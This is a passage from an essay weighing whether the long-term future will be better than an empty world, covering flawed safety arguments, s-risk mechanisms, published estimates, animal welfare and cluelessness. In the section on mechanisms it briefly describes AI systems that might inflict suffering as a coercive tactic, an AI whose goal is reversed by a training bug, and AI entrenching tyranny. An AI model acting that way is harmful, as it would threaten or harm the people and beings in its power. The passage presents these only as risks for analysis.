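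Another default, which some people call the masochistic prior, is to believe the most painful option when there is no evidence. This can correct wishful thinking, such as when a failing student blames a professor's accent rather than their own inattention. But it works there because people are known to make excuses for themselves, and no similar fact shows that the most painful account of the distant future is usually right. Which option is most painful also depends on who is asking and how much they have imagined, since someone can nearly always think of something worse.

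A common objection to the masochistic prior is that people can prepare for the worst without expecting it, as homeowners do when they buy fire insurance. Someone who raises the probability of an outcome because it is bad, and then multiplies that probability by how bad it is, counts its badness twice. In the first section's invented table, raising the probability of the horror from 2% to 10% out of caution would make it outweigh all the good futures.

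### What a reassuring argument leaves out

The pessimist has a better argument, which starts from the fact that reassuring arguments can be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure is correct only if the report's reasoning is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then

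P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

Suppose the report's argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening if the argument is flawed. The chance of both is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's own estimate of one in a billion. If the catastrophe did happen, a mistake in the report would be a far better explanation than such an unlikely accident.

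The chance that the report is flawed is probably higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of medical papers if every paper were scrutinized as closely as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers would still escape. Hospital staff give the wrong dose about 1–2% of the time. Experts make mistakes even when the stakes are high and the science is good. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model ignored the contribution of one form of lithium.

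Their main example is the safety of particle colliders. Some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, in the United States, might create a form of matter that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Physicists replied that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout space and haven't destroyed the stars. They estimated the risk at less than two in a billion per year. Their argument had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one error.

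The collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that the analysis ignored the anthropic shadow. They corrected it and got an even lower limit, less than one in a trillion per year. Ord and colleagues treat this as proof that an important safety argument was flawed. If Thomas is right that the anthropic shadow is an illusion, the flaw was in the correction, but experts still made a mistake about whether an experiment could destroy the Earth.

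Ord and colleagues then consider the worry that black holes created by the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva could destroy the Earth, which would have killed 6.5 billion people. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths, the second term of the formula would have to be below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues saw no basis for that much confidence without further work. The collider has since run for years without harm, but that would have been likely even if the risk had been well above this limit.

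They did praise the safety analysis for having three layers of argument, all of which would have to fail before there was any danger. Physicists expect tiny black holes to evaporate immediately. If they didn't evaporate, they would probably keep an electric charge, and the Earth would already have stopped similar ones made by cosmic rays and survived. If they neither evaporated nor kept a charge, either they would grow too slowly to matter, or similar ones would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

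An optimist about the future can also point out that tyrants die, that they have rivals, and that most people resist cruelty. But having several safeguards adds protection only to the extent that they can fail separately, and one event might remove more than one of them. For example, a world government with an army of machines would have no foreign rivals and would need few willing soldiers.

One objection to the formula is that uncertainty can lower a probability as easily as raise it. That is true of moderate probabilities, but almost any alternative to one in a billion is higher. Another objection is that the formula would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that no plausible mechanism connects the pencil to the end of the world, so not dropping it is just as likely to destroy the world and the two risks cancel.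 They also apply the formula to their own method. Even someone who is 90% sure that the method is wrong should raise the report's estimate from one in a billion to about one in ten million.

The argument from normality isn't a calculation like the physicists', but the formula still applies. Suppose someone is 95% confident that whatever has prevented horrors will go on preventing them, in which case the chance of one is one in a million. If the argument fails, they put the chance at 2%. Then

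P(horror) = 0.95 × 0.000001 + 0.05 × 0.02 ≈ 0.001, or 0.1%.

Nearly all of this total comes from the second term, so a first estimate of one in a billion would barely change it. The optimist could lower the total only by becoming more confident in the argument or by showing that a horror would be unlikely even if the argument failed.

| Confidence in the argument | Chance of a horror if it fails | Total |
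|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20% | 1% |
| 95% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 95% | 0.02% | 0.001% |
| 99.9% | 2% | 0.002% |

The pessimist still has to justify the 2%. A future that isn't normal could be empty, strange or wonderful rather than horrible, and choosing 2% because it sounds modest would be another appeal to ignorance. As with the pencil, we have little reason to worry about a horror that has no plausible mechanism.

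### How a horror could come about

Writers on s-risks have proposed several mechanisms, and nearly all have some precedent on a smaller scale. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* reviews most of them.

Conflict can cause suffering that nobody wants. A threat works only if the other side believes it, so a threatener may deliberately make it impossible to back down. Suppose the threatener gains 10 if the other side gives in and loses 20 if the threat has to be carried out. If q is the chance that the other side gives in, the threat is worth making when 10q > 20(1 − q), so q must be above two thirds. A rational threatener might therefore accept almost a one in three chance of doing something that leaves everyone worse off. DiGiovanni expects the usual causes of war between rational parties to apply to powerful AI systems, and thinks these systems might cause suffering as a tactic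 even if none of them valued suffering.

But both sides can see in advance that carrying out the threat would be the worst result, which gives them a strong reason to bargain. Nuclear powers have threatened each other's cities for more than seventy years without attacking them. Parties that can commit to a threat may also be able to commit to a treaty. And most threats are to kill or destroy. Carrying them out could empty the world, which would be a catastrophe but not a horror in the sense used here.

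Cruelty is a more direct cause. Psychologists have found that sadism tends to occur with psychopathy, narcissism and a talent for manipulation, so people who enjoy causing suffering may be unusually good at gaining power. EA Forum's *Risks from malevolent actors* suggests that people with such traits are more likely than average to reach powerful positions. Ideology may be just as dangerous. According to *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, fanatics may think it good to inflict extreme suffering on wrongdoers, who could include everyone who doesn't share their beliefs. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* adds that they might keep these values even after careful reflection, so the worst futures may come from AI that does exactly what a fanatic intends.

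Few people want to cause suffering indiscriminately, and even a cruel ruler usually has other aims. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that mere conquerors, unlike fanatics, would have no reason to make their subjects suffer forever. A correlation between personality traits is also weak evidence of how often a sadist could gain power over everyone, or for how long. For cruelty to produce a lasting worldwide horror, a cruel person or movement would have to win, defeat all resistance and still want people to suffer afterwards.

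DiGiovanni also considers how an AI might come to want suffering by accident. Most goals have nothing to do with suffering, so an AI with random goals would probably be indifferent to it. But developers who tried to make an AI reduce suffering, and almost succeeded, might produce one that increased it. OpenAI once trained a language model to avoid outputs that people rated badly, but a bug made it produce them instead. The stakes were low, but the case shows that a single error can reverse a goal. Such an error would still have to go unnoticed in testing, and in a system powerful enough to impose its goal on the world.

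Suffering as a by-product doesn't require cruelty. Slaveholders mostly wanted cheap labour, and meat producers want cheap meat. Meat producers killed about 10 billion land animals in 1970 and about 70 billion in 2020. DiGiovanni imagines future civilisations running vast numbers of digital minds as workers, simulating the evolution of life in detail, or spreading wild animals to other planets. *Digital Minds* notes that digital minds could multiply very quickly and might each live through many lifetimes in a few hours, so any suffering among them could soon exceed all the suffering that exists now.

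This is probably the best-supported mechanism, because it has already operated on a very large scale with the approval of ordinary people. The main doubt is whether it would continue. New ways of making meat may end the demand for farmed animals. Nobody knows whether digital minds would be conscious, or how hard it would be to design them not to suffer. Even weak concern for their welfare would prevent most of the harm if this were easy, but the history of farming gives little reason to expect people to pay for it if it were expensive.

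Permanent tyranny has the clearest recent precedents. The Khmer Rouge killed about a quarter of Cambodia's population in four years. *Stable totalitarianism*, by the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, notes that such regimes have ended through war, resistance at home or changes after a leader's death. AI might make all three less likely by giving one state an overwhelming military advantage, watching every citizen, and enforcing a dictator's wishes after his death. But AI might also help citizens organise, and other countries have strong reasons to stop anyone who tries to dominate them.

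Caplan (Econlib, 2005) asked whether totalitarian regimes had been short-lived by nature or by accident. Hitler's regime lasted less than thirteen years because it lost a war, and the Soviet Union and China became much less murderous after Stalin and Mao died. Those look like accidents that a worldwide regime with a reliable method of succession could avoid. But a lasting tyranny isn't necessarily worse than an empty world, since many people who lived under the milder decades of communist rule presumably had lives worth living. So only part of the probability of permanent tyranny should count towards the probability of a horror.

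Competition could also produce a horror without anyone intending it. If many groups compete and nobody can restrain them, those that spread fastest will come to dominate, whatever life is like for their members. Natural selection worked this way for hundreds of millions of years and produced animals that feel pain and fear because those feelings helped their ancestors survive. Minds that could copy themselves might face similar pressure in a future economy. DiGiovanni also thinks some methods of training AI systems might favour a tendency to harm others, as evolution sometimes did in humans.

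Selection favours misery only where misery gives a competitive advantage, though. If contented workers produce more, competition will favour contentment. People can also restrain competition, as they did when they banned child labour. Restraining it everywhere would probably require worldwide cooperation or a single dominant power, and a dominant power might become a permanent tyranny. A world that protects itself well against either unrestrained competition or permanent tyranny may be more exposed to the other.

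These mechanisms make it possible to examine the 2%. Suppose each requires four steps, such as a regime arising, dominating the world, making itself permanent and making life worse than nothing. If each step has a one in four chance given the ones before it, each mechanism has a probability of about 0.4%, and five that can't happen together add up to about 2%. If each step instead has a one in ten chance, the total is 0.05%. Both sets of guesses are defensible, but the first total is about forty times the second.

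People tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely things will happen, so dismissing the mechanisms one at a time can create false confidence. But a detailed story about one mechanism can seem more probable than it is, because every added detail is another thing that has to happen.

### What estimates people have published

Few public estimates of the probability of horrors exist, and none is based on a record of past cases. The best-defined is Caplan's estimate for tyranny. In a chapter of a book on global catastrophic risks, which he quoted on Econlib (2008), he gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more. He admitted that this involved guesswork and said he had never lost sleep over the possibility. He also feared that overblown worries about other catastrophes might lead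 people to create a world government, which would make such a regime possible.

80,000 Hours puts the chance of stable totalitarianism over roughly the next century below 1%. It gives a dictator a 5% chance of succeeding if success is possible and someone tries, so the total stays below 1% as long as the chance of both conditions being met is below 20%. 80,000 Hours says the 5% could be much too high or much too low.

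If Caplan's 5% were spread evenly over a thousand years, it would be about 0.5% per century, which is similar to the 80,000 Hours estimate. The two estimates aren't independent, though, because 80,000 Hours had read Caplan. They also cover different things, since 80,000 Hours is considering a regime that might last for many millennia or forever.

Estimates of how likely horrors are in general mostly compare them with extinction. 80,000 Hours' profile of s-risks guesses that outcomes worse than human extinction have a very low probability, much lower than extinction. DiGiovanni, who wants more people to work on preventing such outcomes, also thinks that the worst of them seem much less likely than extinction. His agreement is some evidence for this view, because someone who campaigns against a danger has little reason to play it down. Much higher figures usually assume that something has already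 gone wrong. For example, the critic's 30% for a weak dystopia assumes that humans build a misaligned superintelligence.

The most recent evidence concerns digital minds, meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 researchers, forecasters and other experts in early 2025. The median respondent gave a 90% chance that such minds are possible in principle and a 65% chance that someone will create them by 2100. Fifty-two respondents also rated the total welfare they expected digital minds to have ten years after the first one, assuming that the first was an AI system created by 2040. On a scale from 1 (strongly negative) to 7 (strongly positive), with 4 as neutral, the median rating was 5 and the mean 4.4, but 20% expected welfare to be negative overall.

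The optimistic respondents thought that developers might design digital minds to be happy, that happy minds might work better, and that the minds might be able to change their own unpleasant states. The pessimists expected developers to optimise for usefulness and users to treat the minds as tools. Some feared that training might be painful.

A fifth of the experts expected a negative result, which doesn't mean that experts gave such a result a 20% probability. A negative result also need not be a horror, because digital minds could have slightly negative welfare in a world that was good overall. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably includes too many people who think digital minds are likely or important. Still, a substantial minority of informed people expect suffering as a by-product, at least in a mild form.

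| Source | Outcome | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan on Econlib | Totalitarian world government within 1,000 years, lasting at least 1,000 | 5% | Judgement from the history of such regimes |
| 80,000 Hours | Stable totalitarianism, over about a century | Below 1% | Several guesses multiplied together |
| 80,000 Hours on s-risks | Outcomes worse than human extinction | Much lower than extinction | A guess |
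| DiGiovanni | The worst s-risks | Much lower than extinction | Review of mechanisms |
| Caviola and Saad | Negative total welfare among digital minds | 20% of respondents expect it | Survey |

Apart from the critic's 30%, these estimates describe the future as it looks now, before any catastrophe. A collapse or a loss of human control could remove some of the protections that the argument from normality relies on. If such an event lowered someone's confidence in that argument from 95% to 50%, and nothing else changed, their probability of a horror would rise from 0.1% to 1%.

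Whether a 0.1% chance of a horror is negligible depends on how bad the horror would be. It would have to be worth −900 to cancel out a 90% chance of a good future worth 1. Some people think that extreme suffering on a large scale could be that bad, and others think that nothing could. So people who agree about every probability in this dispute can still disagree about premise 7.

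## Whether a future like the present would be a good one

Premise 3 of the optimist's argument is that the present is tolerable. People argue at length about whether the future will resemble the present, but they usually don't examine this premise. If the present is bad overall, any argument that the future will resemble it is a reason for pessimism.

The word "optimism" makes the premise easy to overlook. The philosopher Olivier Massin, in *Defining Optimisms*, applies it to three separate attitudes.

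| Kind of optimism | What the optimist does |
|---|---|
| Factual | Believes that something is probable enough and would be good enough |
| Focal | Pays more attention to the better side of things than its share of the whole |
| Axiological | Believes that good is stronger than bad |

Factual optimists believe that something will happen and that it would be good, and they can be wrong about either. Two people may agree that immigration will rise, but only one may be optimistic about it, because only one thinks it would be good. In the argument about the future, premise 3 supplies the belief that the outcome would be good.

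A focal optimist and a focal pessimist can agree about the facts but differ in what they pay attention to. If a glass is two-thirds full of wine, they can agree about how much wine there is and how good it is, but the optimist gives the wine more than two-thirds of her attention. Someone who thinks of the present as a world of farms and families, and pictures the fields more readily than the chicken sheds, may be a focal optimist without knowing it.

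Focus can also affect decisions. The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a method for making choices when nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes. A person with a degree of optimism h, between 0 and 1, weights each option's best outcome by h and its worst by 1 − h. Suppose the best future is worth 1 and the worst −10, as in the first section's invented table, and an empty world is worth 0. Letting history continue is then better than an empty world only if h − 10(1 − h) > 0, so h must be above 10/11, or about 0.91. Someone that optimistic need not think a good future is likely, since by assumption they can't assign it a probability.

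Axiological optimism is the view that good is stronger than bad, and it makes no claim about the future. Massin gives the example of beauty. As Michelangelo carved his Pietà, each further degree of beauty may have counted for more than the last. Massin thinks people are right to focus on the good only if good is stronger in this way. With pleasure and pain, it seems more likely that pain is stronger.

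### Adding up the present

The best evidence for optimism concerns people. William MacAskill judges in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that most people have lives with positive wellbeing. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu accept this for the sake of argument in their reply to him, *On the prospects of longtermism* (2024). Violence, disease and poverty have also declined over the long run.

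Anthis counts this progress as a reason for optimism, but notes that a long-running American survey has found little change in happiness since 1972, apart from a dip during the Covid-19 pandemic. Americans became much richer over that period. People may get used to what they have, and if so, more wealth may not make them much happier. But Anthis adds that their happiness could be stuck well above zero.

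MacAskill (2025) is much less positive about the world as a whole in *Better Futures*, a series of essays published by the research organisation Forethought. In one essay, *No Easy Eutopia*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that most people since the invention of farming have lived amid a moral catastrophe, such as slavery or the subjugation of women, and that often even the victims did not see it as wrong. Both writers think we live amid one too.

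People with different moral views see different catastrophes in the present. Opponents of abortion point to more than 70 million abortions a year, environmentalists to the loss of species, and people who care equally about all countries to the millions of children who die from easily preventable diseases. MacAskill and Moorhouse do not claim that the present is worse than extinction on any of these views. An optimist can therefore accept most of the list and still call a future like the present "tolerable", which is a low standard.

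Farmed animals are a harder problem for the optimist. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the animals' suffering may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing, so the world may be no better overall than it was centuries ago.

Wild animals are far more numerous. Anthis lists the view that evolution tends to produce more suffering than happiness among them. In a stable population, each pair of animals leaves on average only two offspring that survive to breed, so if a fish lays a million eggs, nearly all her young die early. Whether these short lives are bad overall depends on what a young fish can feel and how long it takes to die. Anthis also mentions that people who conclude that suffering outweighs happiness may be giving suffering too much weight.

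A rough calculation shows how much depends on these judgements. Suppose there are 8 billion people, 30 billion farmed land animals alive at a time, and 10 trillion wild vertebrates, most of them fish. Suppose also that the average farmed animal's life is worth −0.2 and the average wild animal's either −0.001 or +0.001. These values are invented. The table gives totals in billions.

| Who counts | If the average human life is worth +1 | If it is worth +0.5 |
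|---|---|---|
| People | +8 | +4 |
| People and farmed animals | +2 | −2 |
| All three, with wild lives slightly bad | −8 | −12 |
| All three, with wild lives slightly good | +12 | +8 |

The columns differ in where they put the neutral point for a human life. Surveys often ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10. Someone who answers 5 has a good life if the neutral point is 3, but a life of no net value if it is 5, and we can't tell from their answer which is right. Massin credits the philosopher Nicolai Hartmann with noticing that people naturally put the neutral point in the middle of a scale, although it may not belong there.

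Some people reject this kind of sum because they think no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering. On that view, the present world is worse than an empty one because it contains torture, and any future that resembles it would be too. *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"* objects that his book never discusses whether happy lives can outweigh miserable ones. That is a serious gap in a case for optimism, though many people do think happiness can outweigh suffering.

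If total welfare is negative, the present is terrible. The optimist can avoid this conclusion by counting only people's welfare, or by claiming only that a typical person's life will be tolerable. This last claim is quite plausible, but much weaker than the claim that the future will be good overall.

Comparing the world with an empty one can also mislead. In the third row of the table, with human lives at +1, wild animals contribute −10, while people and farmed animals together contribute +2. On these figures, the end of all sentient life would be an improvement, but things would get worse if only people and their livestock disappeared, assuming the wild animals carried on as before.

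If conditions stay the same, a longer future multiplies the value of the present, whether that value is positive or negative. If one year like the present is worth −2, a thousand such years are worth −2,000. MacAskill illustrates how much better the future could be by comparing it with the present extended over an equally long period, but he counts only human lives in that extended present. Including animals could make its total value negative. Continuing today's trends could be even worse than keeping conditions the same, since factory farming didn't exist in 1900 and has grown enormously.

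People may well stop farming animals this way eventually, as they abolished slavery in most of the world, but an optimist who relies on this is no longer assuming that the future will resemble the present. MacAskill and Moorhouse also doubt that moral progress will continue automatically. Mistreated people won many of their rights by protesting, striking and building movements, which chickens can't do. And our impression of progress is partly inevitable, because we judge the past by the values we ended up with.

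### Why good aims may not be enough

MacAskill's main argument for optimism doesn't depend on the future resembling the present. In *What We Owe the Future*, he observes that people sometimes do good things just because they are good, but rarely do bad things for their own sake. Even the worst atrocities have mostly been side effects or means to some further end, and sadists may be partly trying to keep power or show their status. So if people become able to shape the world as they like, some will try to make it as good as possible, but almost nobody will try to make it as bad as possible. MacAskill concludes that the best futures are much more likely than the worst.

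This is a better argument than the normal-world prior because it rests on something that would push the future in a good direction. It could also apply to a civilisation quite unlike ours, if whoever was in charge had roughly human motives.

But MacAskill also thinks that the worst possible world is much worse than the best possible world is good, because the worst experiences are more intense than the best. In *Better Futures* he gives a rough personal estimate that bads such as suffering deserve about 4 to 10 times as much weight as goods such as happiness. Suppose the worst future is likewise 4 to 10 times as bad as the best is good, and the best has a probability of 5%. The two together then have a positive expected value only if the probability of the worst is below 1.25% for a factor of 4, or below 0.5% for a factor of 10.

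Evolution may explain the difference in intensity. An animal that could feel wonderful without eating or breeding would leave few descendants, so natural selection has limited easy pleasures, for example through boredom. The selection pressure to limit pain was weaker. If so, people who learned to redesign minds might be able to create pleasures as intense as the worst pains, and the best futures could be better than anyone now imagines.

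Persson and Savulescu accept that people seldom want harm for its own sake, but deny that this makes a good future likely. They point out that even if the best future is more probable than the worst, a moderately bad one could be more probable than any good one. They also argue that causing harm is much easier than doing good. Anyone with a car can kill a crowd of people today, but hardly anyone could save as many. Bodies and ecosystems depend on many parts working together, so damage to one part can ruin the whole. And a good life takes constant effort to maintain, since a person who does nothing will soon be cold and hungry.

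For these reasons, Persson and Savulescu expect people to do great harm without wanting to. People favour themselves and those close to them, and often harm strangers as a means or a side effect of getting some smaller benefit. They also make mistakes, and a mistake with a powerful technology could far more easily create a hell than a paradise.

Persson and Savulescu's argument gives more reason to doubt that the future will be good than to expect horrors. Most of their examples show how easy it is to kill, and killing everyone would leave an empty world, whereas a world of lasting misery would need someone or something to keep its victims alive. They also say that people have invented weapons of mass destruction but nothing that could do a comparable amount of good. Vaccines are a fair counterexample, since smallpox killed around 300 million people in the twentieth century before vaccination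 eradicated it. But eradication took many people many years, while a nuclear war could kill that many people in a day.

Farmers have a financial reason to keep animals alive until slaughter, even in terrible conditions. Anthis notes that this supports more than one conclusion about people's motives. Hardly anyone wants the animals to suffer, which fits MacAskill's view that people mostly want good things. But enormous numbers of animals suffer anyway, which suggests that good intentions matter less than he thinks. The harm is also arguably deliberate, since people know about it, could end it and choose not to.

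Threats are a problem because they give people a reason to aim at harm. In an example from *Better Futures*, Bob cares a great deal about animals and Alice doesn't, so she threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless he gives her resources. Whether or not Bob gives in, he will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without her. Alice doesn't want the suffering for its own sake, but she threatens it because Bob hates it. Someone making threats could look for terrible outcomes as carefully as an altruist looks for good ones. But the reasons to expect both sides to bargain instead still apply.

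Our descendants may also have different motives. People's willingness to cooperate with strangers comes partly from brains that have changed little throughout recorded history. Suppose people learn to alter their brains to make themselves less anxious, but become slightly more impulsive as a side effect. These more impulsive people then choose the next alteration, and after many generations their descendants may want things that nobody today would recognise as good. A government might also alter its subjects to make them conform, and inadvertently make them more hostile to outsiders.

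People could equally make themselves kinder. Persson and Savulescu think some moral enhancement of this kind, possibly by biological means, is necessary to protect the future. So the possibility that motives will change weakens any prediction that relies on what people want now, but it is not evidence that the future will be bad.

### Attempts at an overall verdict

Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018) consider the slightly different question of whether preventing human extinction is good in expectation, and argue in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* that it is. If humans died out, another species on Earth might eventually build a civilisation, or aliens might settle this part of the universe. Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that these possibilities make preventing human extinction more valuable. The argument depends on humans doing better than whoever would replace them.

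They also suggest that with more knowledge or reflection, people might come to care about things beyond Earth, which would be another reason to want humans to survive. Efforts to prevent extinction may also prevent lesser catastrophes, whose effects could last a very long time. Critics have challenged their ethical premises and their predictions about future civilisations.

Even if Brauner and Grosse-Holz are right, the future might be worse than an empty world. If humans would produce a future worth −1 and their replacements one worth −3, preventing human extinction would be worth +2. That would be a good reason to prevent it, but it wouldn't justify optimism in the sense used here.

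Anthis is more doubtful. He scored the main considerations on both sides by how strongly they supported a positive or negative expected value for humanity's expansion into space. Many of them come in opposing pairs. For example, evolution can favour both altruism and suffering, and future beings may cooperate or threaten each other.

One of the most important pairs concerns whether the beings who can suffer will also be able to protect themselves. Adults who can leave a miserable job often do, and a world where every sentient being could leave a bad situation would probably be fairly good. Farmed animals can't leave, and neither could a digital mind whose owner controlled the computer it ran on. Anthis expects the far future to contain many small, strange minds without political power. He also thinks their builders might be able to give them tasks without giving them the capacity to suffer.

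He then combined the scores in several ways, using his own estimates and other people's.

| Total | Share of results |
|---|---|
| Highly negative | About 30% |
| Weakly negative | 40% |
| Weakly positive | 30% |
| Highly positive | Almost none |

These shares show how often different scores and methods of adding them up gave each result, not how likely the future is to turn out good or bad. The considerations also overlap, so it is easy to count the same evidence twice. Anthis tells readers to be very skeptical of all such estimates, and concludes only that the expected value is not highly positive.

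### How hard the best futures are to reach

In *Better Futures*, MacAskill and Moorhouse set a much higher standard. They assign a value of 0 to extinction and 1 to the best future humanity could feasibly reach, and ask how likely we are to reach at least 0.5. They argue that only a narrow range of futures would qualify.

They test this with what they call a common-sense utopia, in which a hundred billion people live happily and almost entirely as they please, without war or unnecessary suffering, and animals hardly suffer either. Most people would probably be delighted with it, but it could still miss most of the value that is possible. If value grows in proportion to the number of happy lives, a utopia confined to our solar system has very little value compared with one that fills many galaxies. Other futures could go wrong without their inhabitants noticing. People might treat digital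 minds as property, or fill the universe with blissful beings who have no friends and learn nothing, which would be a disaster if friendship and knowledge matter in themselves.

MacAskill and Moorhouse explain how one flaw could do so much damage with a model in which value is the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. Suppose six factors score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. Their average is 0.78, but their product is only 0.02. If there are N independent factors and each is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, the average product is

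(1/2)^N.

With five factors this is about 0.03. Three-quarters of futures score below 0.034, while the best one in a thousand score at least 0.48.

The model is little help in assessing futures bad enough to have negative value, because a product of positive numbers is always positive. It also relies on multiplying the factors. If they were added instead, a future with one serious flaw could still be nearly as good as the best. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore examine various moral theories as well, and conclude that on most plausible ones, only a narrow range of futures would come close to the best.

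Some of these theories put a ceiling on the value of good things and count bad things separately. Suppose a utopia around a single star reaches more than half of that ceiling, and misery around a single star does as much harm as the utopia does good. A civilisation could then settle 10²² stars, make life splendid around all but one of them, and still fall short of half the best possible value. A small amount of misery matters less in theories that let good and bad things offset each other before the ceiling applies. In one invented comparison, MacAskill and Moorhouse give the common-sense utopia a value of 0.0001 on a theory without a ceiling and 0.8 on theories with one.

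People might still reach a narrow target if they aimed at it. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, but engineers worked out which ones do and built many aeroplanes. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that most people will agree on what is best and try to bring it about. They have more hope that people with different values will trade. If most people wanted a common-sense utopia and a minority wanted to fill the universe with happy lives, the majority could have the Milky Way and the minority the other galaxies. Both groups would get nearly everything they wanted, though threats could spoil such bargains.

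MacAskill has changed his estimate because of these arguments. In *What We Owe the Future*, he put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. He later raised this to nearly 10%, and then settled on 5–10%. These figures are low but positive, and 5% of the best feasible future could be far better than the present.

The EA Forum featured the series in April 2026 (Tremlett 2026, *Better Futures Highlight Week*). One commenter in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns against thinking of a future with a tiny fraction of the best possible value as barren. Even our world with all the harm and pain removed might achieve only a tiny fraction, but the joy and freedom in it would be real. Another accepts that the target is narrow but prefers to think of society as a ship drifting through better and worse waters, so that improving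 the ship matters more than choosing a destination.

The contributor who warns against calling such futures barren is right that the optimist needs only a tolerable future. That is all Premise 4 predicts, and a tolerable future can still waste nearly all of its potential. The narrow target argument therefore counts against complacency about how good the future will be, but much less against expecting a tolerable one.

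MacAskill gives a reason to expect less from futures in which humanity only just survives. A world that needs saving from extinction is more likely than other worlds to be badly coordinated, poorly led or vulnerable in the long run. Those weaknesses will probably remain even if someone prevents the disaster.

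## What can be believed about outcomes nobody can assess

People often end this dispute by saying that nobody can know what the distant future will be like. An optimist may mean by this that there is no reason to worry, a pessimist that there is no reason for confidence, and someone else that neither of them should hold a view. Who is right depends partly on how complete our ignorance is.

The mildest kind is ordinary uncertainty, where we know what could happen and have good grounds for giving each outcome a probability. If an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 black ones, the chance of drawing a red ball is one third.

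A probability is imprecise if the evidence supports a range but no particular number within it. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, gives an example from Daniel Ellsberg. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow, in unknown proportions. The chance of drawing red is one third, but the chance of drawing black could be anything from zero to two thirds. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability distribution fits both choices. The first makes sense only if the chance of black is below one third, and the second only if the chance of yellow is below one third, but the two chances must add up to two thirds. Some philosophers therefore represent such a belief by a set of probability distributions instead of just one.

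Being unaware of a possible outcome is a deeper problem than not knowing its probability. If nobody has said what is in an urn, someone who reaches in for a ball may be stung by a wasp, however carefully they estimated the chances of each colour. Someone who knows only that the urn contains an animal is still partly unaware, because it could be a kitten or a scorpion. In the Middle Ages, a charitable person who hoped to benefit people a thousand years later might have paid for a crusade. It would probably not have occurred to them that experimental science could matter more.

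### When unknown effects cancel out

Philosophers have mostly discussed this ignorance as a problem for choosing between actions. In 2000 James Lenman used it to argue against consequentialism, the view that only consequences make actions right or wrong. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, a forum post named after Lenman's article, sets out his argument that an adequate ethical theory has to guide us, and that consequentialism can't because we have no idea what the long-term results of our actions will be. The post replies that distant consequences would matter even if nobody could foresee them, and that they do not undermine ordinary judgements of expected value.

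Mogensen illustrates the worry with a story that a priest, Max Tremmel, told about his predecessor, Johann Kühberger. Kühberger said that as a child he had saved another boy, Adolf Hitler, from drowning in the Danube.

Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, rejects two easy answers to Lenman. The effects of an action need not fade with time. Someone who helps an old woman across the road delays other people by a few seconds, which can change which child a couple conceives. Everything that child ever does is then partly a result of the help. We also can't expect the good and bad effects to add up to almost nothing. If each effect is equally likely to be +1 or −1, the total's average distance from zero grows from about 8 after 100 effects to about 80 after 10,000.

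We therefore can't know which action will turn out best, but Greaves thinks we can still compare the actions' expected values. For every story in which helping the woman leads to a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping her does. We should give both stories the same probability, so they don't affect the comparison. This reasoning uses a restricted form of the principle of indifference, and Greaves points out that people rely on something similar when they interpret medical trials. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that her distinction between harmless and troubling cases fails, and that cluelessness is a worse problem than she believes.

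Greaves's stories cancel because the same dictator could follow from either action. When someone asks whether the future will be better than an empty world, only the future can contain unknown dictators and benefactors. An optimist therefore can't use her reasoning to set unknown goods and evils aside and consider only the ordinary future we can foresee. They would cancel only if unknown futures were good as often as they are bad, and by as much, which Greaves's argument does not show.

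### When nobody can weigh the reasons

Greaves thinks cluelessness is a real problem when there are serious reasons on both sides and it is unclear how to weigh them. Her example is a charity that gives out bednets to prevent malaria. The nets save children's lives but also affect population size. There are reasons to think a larger population would do more harm than good, and reasons to think the opposite. These reasons aren't mirror images of each other, so we can't assume they balance.

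Much of what might follow a catastrophe is impossible to assess. Scarce labour might make workers freer, as it did in western Europe after the Black Death, but fear might lead survivors to accept a tyrant. Not knowing which effect would be stronger is no reason to treat them as equally strong.

Greaves tentatively suggests that a rational person in this position would have a set of probabilities. But she allows that everyone may have to settle on a single number, in which case they can compare expected values as usual.

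Mogensen draws a more radical conclusion from the same kind of case, comparing the bednet charity with one that grants wishes to seriously ill children. When he wrote, saving a young child's life with bednets cost about $4,500, while an average wish cost $7,500. The bednet charity looks clearly better on these figures, but saving lives may also slightly change the chance of human extinction, through population, economic growth or technology, and nobody knows in which direction. He cites an estimate that lowering that chance by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. Effects far too small to detect could therefore outweigh the charities' known effects.

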